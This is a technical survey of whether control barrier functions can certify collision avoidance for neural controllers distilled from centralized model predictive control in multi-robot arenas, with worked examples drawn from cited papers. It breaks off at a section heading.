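# Whether control barrier functions can certify collision avoidance in neural controllers distilled from centralized model predictive control

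## The teacher, the student and the barrier condition

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning ahead. A computer uses a mathematical model of the machine to find the best sequence of actions over the next second or so, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the machine's new state. The plan can include hard constraints, such as a minimum distance between robots, and under known conditions one can prove that the constraints will always hold. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the machine's state that is positive where the machine is safe. It turns safety into an inequality that each action must satisfy.

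Centralized model predictive control is slow for a team of robots, and it needs every robot's state in one place. Engineers therefore train a neural network (the student) to imitate the planner (the teacher), and run a copy of the network on each robot. The teacher comes with a proof that the robots never collide. It is an open question whether the student can have such a proof too, and whether control barrier functions can supply it.

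*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) provides a good running example. Disc-shaped robots of radius 0.15 m move in a 10 m square among two or four round obstacles with radii between 0.4 and 1.2 m. The robots start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 4 m and each must reach the opposite point, so they all cross in the middle, where the obstacles are. The controller acts every 0.05 s, and no robot exceeds 2 m/s along either axis. In the simpler version, an action sets a robot's velocity (a single integrator). In the harder version, it sets the acceleration, up to 6 m/s² (a double integrator). Two robots collide when their centres are less than 0.30 m apart. The teacher in the paper is a safety filter, a module that changes a proposed action as little as possible to make it safe, but an MPC could be the teacher in the same arena.

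### How the teacher plans

Such an MPC is centralized in the sense of Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*: one node collects the data of all the robots and decides for each of them. Write x for the joint state (all positions and, with double integrators, all velocities), u for the joint action, and f for the model, which gives the next state from the present one. Every 0.05 s the controller looks for actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimize some cost, for instance the summed distance to the goals plus a charge for violent manoeuvres. N is the horizon. The search has to respect:

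- the model, so that x(0) is the measured state and x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k));
- the limits on speed and acceleration;
- collision avoidance at every planned step, meaning ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≥ 0.30 m for the positions of every pair of robots, and the matching condition for obstacles and walls;
- a terminal condition, which requires x(N) to lie in a chosen terminal set.

The controller applies u(0), then solves the optimization again 0.05 s later. With twenty robots and a one-second horizon, the optimization has 800 variables and 3,800 nonconvex pairwise distance constraints, which is a large part of why the method is slow.

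The proof depends on the terminal condition. Without it, a plan can satisfy every constraint for all N steps and still end with a robot moving at 2 m/s a few centimetres from an obstacle. One step later, the horizon has moved forward and no plan satisfies the constraints. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) solves this problem for a single mobile robot by pairing a terminal set with a simple terminal controller that keeps the robot inside the set without violating any constraint. For the team, an obvious choice is the set of states in which every robot is stationary at a permitted distance from everything else. The terminal controller then does nothing, and the robots stay where they are. The motion planner *CIAO* (2020) imposes this kind of full stop at the end of its horizon.

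Suppose the problem has a solution u(0), …, u(N−1), which leads through x(1), …, x(N), with x(N) in the terminal set. The robots carry out u(0) and, if the model is exact, arrive at x(1). The remaining actions u(1), …, u(N−1), followed by one action of the terminal controller, are a solution to the new problem that starts at x(1). The remaining actions lead through x(2), …, x(N), which satisfied every constraint in the old problem and also do so in the new one. The terminal controller's action starts inside the terminal set and therefore ends inside it, at a state that satisfies the constraints. By the same reasoning, every later problem also has a solution. This property is called recursive feasibility. The feasible set is the set of states from which the problem has a solution. Every solution requires the present state to be free of collisions, so a team that starts in the feasible set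 never collides.

This argument requires a stored plan, but the plan need not be optimal. The action u(0) is safe because it is followed by a stored sequence of actions that ends in a standstill. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can fall back on the shifted plan and the guarantee still holds.

A terminal set of rest states is easy to write down, but it excludes states from which the team could have continued safely. A double-integrator robot can slow by at most 0.3 m/s per step, so it needs seven steps to stop from full speed. With a horizon of three steps, the feasible set contains no robot moving faster than 0.9 m/s. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that sets of rest states can drastically reduce the region in which the controller works, but that larger invariant sets are extremely hard to compute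 for nonlinear systems. According to the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), if the terminal set is the largest possible invariant set, the feasible set equals it.

Moving obstacles are another difficulty because, as Benders and colleagues point out, the leftover plan satisfied the old constraints but may not satisfy the updated ones. This requires an assumption about the environment, such as known regions that contain the obstacles at each future time. Finally, the constraints apply only at the planned instants. Two robots passing in opposite directions, each at 2 m/s, move 0.2 m relative to one another in one step, enough to overlap by almost 2 cm between two samples that both satisfy the constraints. A planner needs a small margin to rule this out.

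Versions of the argument exist for teams of robots. *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution* (2022) proves that robots that start collision-free stay collision-free. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) obtains recursive feasibility from terminal fixed points and planes that separate the robots, but leaves convergence for further analysis. That gap is typical. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety (nothing bad happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). Recursive feasibility guarantees only safety, since a team that deadlocks and never moves again still satisfies every constraint.

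### Forward invariance and the barrier condition

A set is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once in the set, stays there. The shifted-plan argument is a proof that the feasible set is forward invariant under the teacher. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety as exactly this property, and they check it without any planning, by describing the set with a function. Let h be a smooth function of the state and let the safe set consist of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a pair of velocity-controlled robots Gadipudi and colleagues use

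h = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − (0.30 + ρ), with a margin ρ of 0.2 m.

So h reaches zero when the centres are 0.5 m apart, and the robots touch at h = −0.2. Every pair, obstacle and wall has its own h, and the team is in the safe set when every h is nonnegative.

Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, as long as the gradient of h does not vanish at the edge, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This condition is awkward as a control rule because it allows any speed up to the edge and then requires an instant stop. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is too strict. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that this makes every smaller set of the form h ≥ c invariant as well. Two robots could then never come closer together than they started, so they could not get across the arena.

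The barrier condition lies between the two:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0.

The gain α is positive, so h may fall quickly far from the edge but only slowly close to it. A function h is a CBF if at every state some allowed action satisfies the condition. (Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh, but the linear form is enough for what follows.) With the gain of 3 per second that Gadipudi and colleagues use, robots whose centres are 0.9 m apart have h = 0.4 and may approach each other at up to 1.2 m/s. At 0.6 m they may approach at up to 0.3 m/s, and at 0.5 m they may not get any closer. If two robots are heading for each other at full speed, the condition starts to limit their approach at a distance of about 1.8 m.

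The proof that the condition keeps h nonnegative is short. Multiply it by exp(αt). The left side becomes exp(αt)(ḣ + αh), which is the time derivative of exp(αt)h. A quantity whose derivative is never negative never falls below its starting value, so exp(αt)h(t) ≥ h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ exp(−αt) h(0) ≥ 0.

The inequality is also useful outside the safe set. If a gust pushes the robots to a state with h(0) < 0, the lower bound on h rises back towards zero as long as the actions keep satisfying the condition there.

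Digital controllers act in steps of length Δt, and the corresponding requirement is

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now), with 0 < αΔt ≤ 1.

Applying the barrier condition t times gives h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵗ h(0) ≥ 0. Both *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) and *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) contain this formula with a single constant γ in place of αΔt. In the arena αΔt is 0.15, so the robots may reduce h by at most 15% of its current value in one step.

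Does the continuous condition, checked only when the controller acts, deliver the discrete one? Not in general, because the action stays fixed for 0.05 s while the state moves on. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles the gap by bounding how much the condition can change within a step and requiring that much extra. For velocity-controlled discs the geometry does the work. Distance is a convex function of position, which means that along a straight path it never shrinks faster than it does at the start. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to write

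h(next) ≥ h(now) + Δt·ḣ ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now),

with no approximation anywhere. The same inequality holds at each moment inside the step, so the 2 cm overlap that a planner can miss between samples does not arise here. Velocity control also makes h a CBF almost for free: if all robots stand still then ḣ = 0, and this one action satisfies the conditions of all pairs, obstacles and walls at once.

The proof requires only that the controller's action satisfy an inequality at each state the system visits. It does not involve a plan or depend on how the action was chosen. Ames and colleagues state the theorem for any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output changes at a bounded rate as the state changes) that chooses its actions from those the condition allows. Both a neural network and an optimizer can meet these requirements, which makes CBFs a natural candidate for carrying a guarantee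 from teacher to student. Ames and colleagues also prove the converse result that if some controller keeps a compact set invariant, and the set is described by a smooth function h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then h is a CBF on that set. This suggests looking for a barrier function in the MPC's feasible set.

### When the action sets acceleration

The barrier condition doesn't work for double integrators because the action is an acceleration, which appears in neither h nor ḣ. The function h depends only on positions, and ḣ depends on positions and velocities, so no action can change ḣ + αh at a given instant. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) shows the same problem with one car following another, where the control input is multiplied by zero in the condition. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate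 h before the action appears, which is two here.

Their solution is to apply the condition twice. Define

ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁h, and require ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0.

The requirement is ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0, and ḧ contains the acceleration. The earlier proof now applies twice. It first shows that the requirement keeps ψ₁ nonnegative, and then that h stays nonnegative, because ψ₁ ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier condition on h. Both h and ψ₁ must be nonnegative at the start. The invariant set is therefore smaller than before, because the robots must be far enough apart and also approaching slowly enough. A robot that is still closing in when h = 0 is outside this set for every choice of α₁.

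Limits on acceleration can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. Gadipudi and colleagues use the gains α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 4. If a robot drives straight at an obstacle at 2 m/s with h = 0.5 m, then ψ₁ = −2 + 1 = −1 and the condition requires 8 m/s² of braking, but the robot can brake at only 6 m/s². Yet full braking would stop it in about a third of a metre, well inside the safe set. A violated high-order condition is thus a much weaker sign of danger than it may seem, and a controller can reach states where the condition is useless as a guide. Within the invariant set, the robot can brake hard enough. On a head-on approach along ψ₁ = 0, it must decelerate at α₁ times its speed, which is at most 4 m/s². However, the convexity trick no longer makes the discrete version exact. Gadipudi and colleagues claim no discrete-time guarantee for their acceleration-controlled training runs, and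 they measure safety empirically at deployment.

### Distillation

Distillation is supervised learning on the teacher's actions. Engineers run the teacher κ offline, record M states x and the action κ(x) at each, and fit the student π by minimizing the average of ‖π(x) − κ(x)‖² over those states. If each robot runs its own copy of π, the input is limited to what that robot can sense, which in the arena is the walls and anything within 2.5 or 3 m.

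For twenty robots, the centralized filter of Gadipudi and colleagues takes 16.9 ms, a third of the control period, while their network takes 0.6 ms per robot regardless of team size. An MPC would presumably take longer than the filter, because it optimizes over a whole horizon while the filter looks only one step ahead. Solving the MPC offline for all states would remove the need for learning. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, note that this works for linear models with quadratic costs, but that the number of cases in the resulting formula can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

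Distillation copies u(0) but not the rest of the plan, on which the proof depends. If the student's action differs even slightly from the teacher's, the team does not reach x(1), so the remaining actions would start from the wrong state. The student does not have those actions to fall back on in any case.

A student with a low training loss can still cause a collision. Suppose two velocity-controlled robots are at the edge of the safe set, with their centres 0.5 m apart. The teacher commands both to stop, but the student sends each towards the other at 2 m/s, and they touch one step later. The squared error at this state is 2² + 2² = 8. If the student matches the teacher perfectly at 999,999 other states, its mean squared error over the million is 0.000008, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 3 mm/s. In general, a mean squared error of m implies that errors of size δ or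 more occur in at most a fraction m/δ² of the training states. It does not limit how large any one of those errors is or determine where they occur.

The student can be expected to make errors when robots are close to colliding. When two robots meet head-on, the teacher may pass on the left or on the right depending on a tiny difference in position, so its action jumps. A continuous network must also output the values in between, which include going straight ahead. A good teacher also avoids near-collisions, so its data contain few examples of recovering from one.

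For these reasons, Alsmeier and colleagues use a uniform bound, ‖π(x) − κ(x)‖ ≤ ε at every state in the domain, and design the MPC to withstand a disturbance of that size. Proving that a network meets such a bound is much harder than reducing its average error.

### Three kinds of shift

Any bound, uniform or average, applies to a particular set of states and assumes a particular model of the robots. Deployment can differ from these in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

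The student's own errors can lead it into unfamiliar states, even when the robots and the kind of scene stay the same. A small error puts the team slightly off the teacher's path, where the student has seen less data and errs a little more, so the deviation grows. Gadipudi and colleagues trained one student only on actions recorded while the filter was running. Without the filter, it collided in 8% of episodes on the scenes it had trained on. With additional training at artificial near-collision states, there were no collisions in 300 episodes.

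The scene can also differ from the training scenes, with more robots, denser obstacles or another layout. The teacher solves the new problem directly, and the shifted-plan argument still applies if the starting state is feasible. The student has to generalize from its training. Gadipudi and colleagues trained students with three acceleration-controlled robots, and these students had no collisions in scenes with up to eight. In random layouts, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3% with twenty.

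The physics can also change, through a heavier payload, a worn motor, wind or a sensor delay. This undermines the teacher's proof as well as the student's, because the robots no longer arrive at the predicted x(1). While the model is accurate, only the student's action is in doubt, and one can check it against the barrier condition. But ḣ is computed from the model, so when the model is wrong, an action can pass the check and still violate the inequality on the real robots.

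### What "certify" can mean

In the strictest sense, a certificate states that the student's action satisfies the barrier condition at every state x with h(x) ≥ 0. By the proof above, the safe set is then forward invariant under the student. The certificate therefore covers the student's own drift, since no error that the condition tolerates can carry the team out of the set. It covers new scenes only if the set includes them, and changed physics only if the model allows for it. The difficulty is in establishing that the condition holds throughout the set. According to Garg and colleagues, methods that learn a barrier function together with a controller have safety guarantees in theory but not in practice, where the guarantees depend on whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

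In a weaker sense, certifying a controller means showing that it is safe with a stated probability. Alsmeier and colleagues describe an early scheme that tests a learned controller on random samples and applies Hoeffding's inequality. If M independently drawn states all pass, then with confidence 1 − β the share of failing states is below √(ln(1/β)/2M). About 35,000 passes give a failing share under 1% with 99.9% confidence. But that share is of single states, weighted by how they were sampled, and an episode in the arena can last 1,000 steps, so the test is a poor guide to whole runs. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a collision bound for velocity-controlled robots that is also per step, and for a run of T steps it grows by a factor of T. It also rests on a coverage assumption, that the deployed student visits no region of states more than C times as often as the training procedure sampled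 it, for some constant C.

In its weakest sense, "certify" means reporting that no collisions were observed in tests. With local sensing, the student controllers tested by Gadipudi and colleagues had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. If the episodes are independent draws from a single distribution, zero failures in n runs put the failure rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.17% here. But the 1,800 episodes cover six settings with 300 episodes each, so the bound for any one setting is about 1%. These bounds apply only to teams of one or three robots in scenes generated like the training scenes.

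## Turning the teacher's guarantee into a barrier function

A provably safe teacher can violate the barrier condition when the barrier function is chosen by hand, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. A student that imitates this teacher perfectly violates the condition too, so checking the student's actions against it cannot certify the student.

### A safe teacher with a large residual

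Suppose a velocity-controlled robot is 0.1 m from the edge of the safe set in front of a wall, so h = 0.1 m, and the teacher's constraints require h ≥ 0 at every planned step. The robot's goal lies exactly on the edge. The teacher's best plan is to drive at 2 m/s for one step of 0.05 s, which covers 0.1 m, and then stand still. This plan satisfies every constraint and ends at rest, so the shifted-plan argument covers it. With α = 3 per second, however, the barrier condition requires ḣ ≥ −0.3 m/s. The teacher's action gives ḣ = −2 m/s, and its CBF residual is therefore

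ν = 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 m/s.

A student with zero approximation error has the same residual. The teacher was never meant to satisfy this inequality, so an engineer who measured the residual might wrongly conclude that the training had failed. The converse theorem of Ames and colleagues shows that suitable actions exist, but not that the MPC chooses them or that 3 per second is the right gain.

A larger gain would fix this particular case. With γ = αΔt in the discrete-time condition, a larger γ permits more aggressive motion but leaves smaller safety margins (*Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, 2026). The robot may cover 1.5 cm in the step at γ = 0.15, while at γ = 1 the condition reduces to h(next) ≥ 0 and the residual disappears.

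With acceleration control, γ = 1 is not enough. Suppose the robot is 0.15 m from the edge and heading for the wall at 2 m/s. Even under full braking, it covers 9.25 cm in the next step, which leaves h at 5.75 cm and satisfies the condition. It then covers at least 7.75 cm in the following step, so no allowed action can keep h above zero. A distance function does not account for braking, but the MPC's constraints do because they require the plan to end at rest.

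One could also add the barrier condition to the MPC as a constraint on every planned step, as the racing controller does. The teacher then has zero residual by construction. According to *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), the drawback is that every predicted state must lie where the barrier function is valid, and for general systems the functions engineers can design are often valid only in small regions. The paper instead builds the barrier function from the MPC.

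### The optimal slack cost as a barrier

They start from the predictive safety filter, an MPC that keeps the usual constraints but minimizes the distance between its plan's first action and the proposed action. The objective doesn't affect whether a plan exists, so the filter has the same feasible set as a teacher with the same constraints and horizon. This set is forward invariant under the filter by the shifted-plan argument.

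The filter has no solution outside the feasible set, so it returns no action if, for example, a gust of wind pushes the robots there. Engineers commonly handle this by softening the constraints. Each planned step i gets a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, and the requirement h(x(i)) ≥ 0 becomes h(x(i)) ≥ −ξᵢ. The controller first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, then finds the best plan with that slack.

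Softening alone does not guarantee that the robots ever return. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint by 5 cm, only at step 8. One step later, the rest of that plan violates it by 5 cm at step 7. The total slack is unchanged, and a new plan with the same total may put the violation back at step 8. The controller could keep postponing the violation without ever removing its cause.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this by making the constraints stricter towards the end of the horizon. Step i must satisfy h(x(i)) ≥ Δᵢ − ξᵢ, where Δ₀ = 0 and Δᵢ increases with i. They use increments of 4 mm for a simulated car. With those increments, the 5 cm violation needs 8.2 cm of slack at step 8 but only 7.8 cm at step 7, so shifting the plan now reduces the slack.

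The plan may also be too short to reach the terminal set. To handle this, they describe the terminal set with a barrier function of its own, h_f. From anywhere in a region around the terminal set, some action must increase h_f, and adding that action to the leftover plan reduces the terminal slack. The added step may need new slack on the ordinary constraints, so the terminal slack carries a weight w, large enough for the total to fall anyway. The optimal slack cost is

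V(x) = min [ w·ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ ],

where the minimum is over all plans that obey the model and the action limits, with h_f(x(N)) ≥ −ξ_N at the end.

Their main theorem is that this optimal cost, V, defines a control barrier function. (They define the safe set as the states where the function is at most zero, so in the convention used here the barrier function is −V.) The safe set consists of the states where V = 0, from which the tightened problem has a plan without slack. In each of these states, some action keeps V at zero. Outside the set, up to a certain level of V, some action reduces V by at least a positive amount that depends continuously on the state. A controller that always takes such actions brings the system back to the safe set, at least in the limit.

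Inside the safe set, this condition requires only that V(next) = 0 and does not limit the speed of approach. In the wall example, the robot reaches the edge at the end of the step. If it has room to back away by 4 mm per step and finish in the terminal set, V is zero at the edge, so the action that had a residual of 1.7 m/s now has none.

The match with the original teacher is not exact, though. Because of the tightening, the set V = 0 is only part of the filter's feasible set, and an ordinary MPC may leave this part without violating its own constraints. But Wabersich and Zeilinger note that one can replace the filter's objective with an ordinary MPC cost and keep the softened, tightened constraints. Every action of the resulting teacher satisfies the new barrier condition. In the example, this teacher would drive at 1.92 m/s and stop 4 mm short of the edge.

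### What recovery is worth to a team of robots

Convergence in the limit does not by itself keep a team of robots safe, because they could collide during recovery. However, the slack cost V bounds the violation. Since Δ₀ = 0, the first slack ξ₀ is the amount by which the present state violates the constraints. V is at least as large as ξ₀ and never rises during recovery. If the constraints use the arena's distance function with its 0.2 m margin and a disturbance leaves the team at V = 0.15, no pair gets more than 0.15 m into the margin at any later sampling instant, so the robots do not touch. The bound is conservative because V sums the slack over the whole horizon.

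The theorem requires continuous dynamics and constraints, bounded sets of actions and of softened states, and a valid terminal barrier whose safe set lies inside the tightest constraints. Recovery also requires an accurate model and no further disturbances. The continuity and boundedness conditions are mild for the arena if the walls and speed limits count as constraints, but a valid terminal barrier is harder to construct. Wabersich and Zeilinger design a quadratic one around a single steady state, using a linearized model, and then verify it on the nonlinear model by solving nonconvex optimizations to global optimality. They suggest that, in practice, restarting a local solver from random points can find the global optimum with high probability, but this does not prove that the barrier is valid.

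Their two demonstrations use a linear system with two states and a car with four. In both, every simulated run that started at the edge of the recovery region returned to the safe set. Twenty acceleration-controlled robots have 80 states and no single resting formation, so the design procedure does not directly apply to them.

Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, drop the assumption of an exact model and allow any disturbance from a known bounded set. The controller plans for an idealized state and adds a feedback term that keeps the real state within a fixed error set around it. The planner tightens its constraints by the size of this error set. For example, if a disturbance moves a velocity-controlled robot by up to 1 cm per step, feedback can cancel each displacement in the next step. The robot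 stays within 1 cm of the plan if the planner reserves 0.2 m/s of the robot's speed for corrections. Without feedback, the allowance would have to grow along the horizon, to 20 cm after twenty steps. Didier and Zeilinger prove that, with feedback and tightened constraints, the problem remains feasible and the safe set is robustly asymptotically stable for any disturbance in the known set. If the error in the student's action has a known bound, it can be treated as such a disturbance, which is the idea behind robust teachers.

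They also merge the two optimizations into one. At every step, the controller minimizes its ordinary cost instead of the slack, and only has to keep the slack cost below a value computed from the previous plan. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of the available decrease the controller may forgo. Convergence still holds, and the teacher has more freedom to pursue its task while it recovers.

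### Other barriers from finite predictions

The slack cost has a practical weakness as a barrier because it is zero everywhere in the safe set, however close the robots are to leaving it. Other constructions measure the remaining margin.

*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues, 2024) constructs a barrier function by starting with a distance function h and subtracting the distance the system will still lose while a fixed stopping controller brings it to a halt. The idea comes from adaptive cruise control, where the subtracted term is the braking distance. For a robot that drives straight at a wall and can brake at 6 m/s², the new function is h − v²/12. At 2 m/s and h = 0.5 m, its value is 0.17 m, and with α = 3 the barrier condition requires 4.5 m/s² of braking. The high-order condition required 8 m/s²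 in the same state, which is more than the robot can deliver. Full braking satisfies the new condition wherever the function is nonnegative, so the acceleration limit can no longer make the condition infeasible.

The result depends on the stopping controller. If it only brakes, a robot that could swerve around an obstacle but not stop in front of it counts as unsafe. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, avoid this by optimizing over all plans. Their function is

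H(x) = max over plans of the smallest h along the plan,

where each plan must reach a set F within the horizon T. From any state in F, the system must be able to continue forever with h at least some δ > 0. F itself need not be invariant. For a vehicle that cannot stop, they choose the positions at least two turning radii plus δ from the obstacle, because from there it can always drive in a circle.

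H is positive inside the safe set and has the units of h, so it measures how close the best plan comes to the edge. The proof that H is a CBF requires that every permitted state outside F can reach F within T, and that H is Lipschitz continuous. The last condition is an assumption about the result of an optimization, and one would have to check it for each system.

*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) gives the most recent construction, which keeps the plan as part of the state, described by a finite list of parameters. One barrier function is the smallest value of h along the predicted motion, and a second requires the motion to end in a known backup set. Another variable records how much of the plan the robot has already used. At each instant a single convex optimization chooses the action and updates the plan. The optimization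 always has a solution by the shifted-plan argument in continuous time, since the robot can follow the stored plan and let the remaining horizon shrink. When no horizon is left, the robot is in the backup set and a backup controller takes over.

They tested the method on a wheeled ground robot in a dense environment, comparing it with nonlinear MPC and two CBF filters over 100 trials. Their controller had no safety violations, reached the goal most often and took the least computing time. It makes an attractive teacher, but its certificate applies to a state and a plan together, so it can't cover a student that outputs only an action. V and H depend only on the state, so one can evaluate them at any state the student reaches.

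### Replacing the optimization with a network

Evaluating V exactly means solving an optimization over the whole horizon. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict V and use it in a filter with a one-step horizon. They learn V rather than the filter's action because V is continuous, whereas the action can jump. The teacher's action also jumps when robots meet head-on, so its barrier may be easier to learn than its behaviour.

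Their test system is a car with four states, two inputs and a horizon of 50 steps. They solved the slack problem at about 10.9 million states and trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons for around four hours. On 10,000 random states, the exact method took 176.5 ms on average, more than three times the car's control period of 50 ms. The network-based filter took 5.3 ms when it required the largest possible decrease in V, and 3.5 ms with a simpler, hand-tuned decrease that does not guarantee a feasible action.

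The speed comes at a cost to the theorem. Suppose the network's prediction is within ε_V of the true V everywhere in the region. The filter can misjudge the largest available decrease by 2ε_V, because it compares two predicted values. Translating the predicted decrease back into a true one costs another 2ε_V. The guarantee for the filter with the largest decrease becomes

V(next) − V(now) ≤ −(guaranteed decrease) + 4ε_V.

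The guaranteed decrease shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, so close to the edge the error term exceeds it and V may rise. For a small enough error, the system still converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set, but the safe set need not be invariant. In simulations with the hand-tuned decrease, less accurate networks left the car further from its constraints, and with a large error it never got back inside them. Tightening the constraints can keep the neighbourhood within the original ones if ε_V is small and known. The theorem needs the maximum error over the region, but Didier and colleagues estimated the error in their experiments by its average over the training data.

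Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, extend the analysis to disturbances, which add another term to the right-hand side. V is zero throughout the safe set, so a slight overestimate there makes a safe state look unsafe and triggers a correction. They therefore train the network on a function that continues below zero inside the set. With its sign reversed, this continuation is the largest margin that a plan can keep at every step, including the terminal one, and is nearly the same as the H of Wiltz and colleagues. In a test with deliberately undertrained networks, the filter's corrections inside the safe set were 9.3 times as large as the exact filter's when the network was trained on plain V, and 3.5 times as large when it was trained on the extended function. When they also required only a fifth of the largest possible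 decrease, the factors fell to 1.9 and 1.35.

### A certified set and an unchecked action

For the teacher with tightened constraints, the exact barrier certifies that every state with V = 0 has at least one allowed action leading to another such state, and that the teacher chooses such an action. The action exists whichever controller is running, because its existence is a property of the robots and their constraints, but the guarantee of choosing it is specific to the teacher.

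Neither part applies to the student. In the earlier example of two robots 0.5 m apart, the teacher stops them and the student drives them into each other. If they have room to retreat, V is zero in this state. It stays zero after the teacher's action but rises to at least 0.2 after the student's. Because both actions start from the same state, evaluating V there cannot distinguish them. Checking the student's action requires putting it into the model and evaluating V(f(x, π(x))).

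This check is necessary even when the imitation error is small. The teacher's action may take the robot exactly to the edge of the safe set, as in the wall example, and an error of 1 cm/s towards the wall then takes it outside the set. The extended function measures how much room the teacher's next state leaves. For velocity-controlled robots, 1 cm of room between a pair allows a combined error of 0.2 m/s towards each other for one step, provided the terminal condition has as much slack.

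The check needs the joint state, which no single robot has. With the exact V, it also requires solving an optimization over the full horizon, the computation that distillation was supposed to avoid. The learned version replaces this optimization with one network evaluation, but passing the check then certifies the next state only if the predicted margin exceeds the network's error at that state.

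## Building the teacher to tolerate the student's errors

A student needs no run-time check or barrier function if the teacher's guarantee covers every action within a distance ε of the teacher's own. An engineer chooses ε, designs an MPC that stays safe under any error up to that size, and then trains a student that meets the bound.

### From an action error to a tighter plan

Write the student's action as the teacher's plus an error, π(x) = κ(x) + e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε. Here ε has to cover every source of error, including what a robot gets wrong because it cannot see the whole team. On a bounded set of states and actions, a smooth model has a Lipschitz constant L_u, meaning that a change in the action changes the next state by at most L_u times as much. Therefore

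f(x, π(x)) = f(x, κ(x)) + w, with ‖w‖ ≤ L_u·ε.

The student's action has the same effect as the teacher's action followed by a small disturbance w. For velocity-controlled robots, L_u is the step length, 0.05 s, so an error of 0.2 m/s displaces the team by at most 1 cm per step.

The push also shifts everything that comes later in the plan. Let L be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference between two states in one step. The deviation is at most L_u·ε after one step. Each further step multiplies it by at most L and may add another L_u·ε, so after n steps it is at most

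rₙ = (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)·L_u·ε = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) · L_u·ε.

Alsmeier and colleagues require the plan to keep this extra distance rₙ from every state constraint at step n. They also tighten the action limits by ε, so that the teacher's action plus the error is still allowed.

The shifted-plan argument now survives the student's errors. Suppose the teacher's plan leads through x(1), x(2) and so on, but the student's action takes the team to x(1) + w. Apply the remaining actions from there. After n of them, the team is at most Lⁿ·L_u·ε away from x(n+1). The old plan kept a distance of rₙ₊₁ from the constraints at that point, and

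rₙ₊₁ − Lⁿ·L_u·ε = rₙ,

which is exactly the distance that the new problem requires at step n. The leftover actions therefore satisfy the tightened constraints. They may miss the terminal set, by up to Lᴺ⁻¹·L_u·ε, so the terminal controller must be able to bring the system back into it in one step from that far away. If it can, the new problem has a solution. The feasible set is then forward invariant under the student, and because r₀ = 0, every state in it is free of collisions. The student does not have to store a plan, since the argument only requires that one exists.

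The terminal condition is harder to meet for a team than for a single robot. The terminal controller must separate robots that end up even a centimetre too close, so keeping every robot still is not enough. Two robots can back away from each other if they have free space behind them, but a robot wedged between several others may not be able to.

The extra distance can also become large. For velocity-controlled robots L = 1 and rₙ is simply n·L_u·ε, so pushes of 1 cm add up to 20 cm after twenty steps, as before. If the model can magnify deviations by 10% per step (L = 1.1), pushes of the same size give

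r₂₀ = (1.1²⁰ − 1)/0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57 m.

A robot of radius 0.15 m could then plan to stop between two obstacles only if the gap were at least 1.44 m wide. Alsmeier and colleagues report a similar effect for a simulated drone that moves only up and down. With L = 1.05, a thrust tolerance of 3 N and a horizon of 30 steps, the tightening removes about 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted velocity range.

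Feedback limits this growth, as it does in Didier and Zeilinger's controller. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018), which made the approach workable for neural networks, assumes that some feedback law makes neighbouring trajectories converge. A number below one then replaces the factor L, so the sum stays bounded however long the horizon is. In the paper's example, a chemical reactor with a horizon of 180 steps, the tightening reaches just over a quarter of the permitted range at the end of the plan. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ in the same problem, an accuracy no trained network could achieve.

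### Testing the bound on random trajectories

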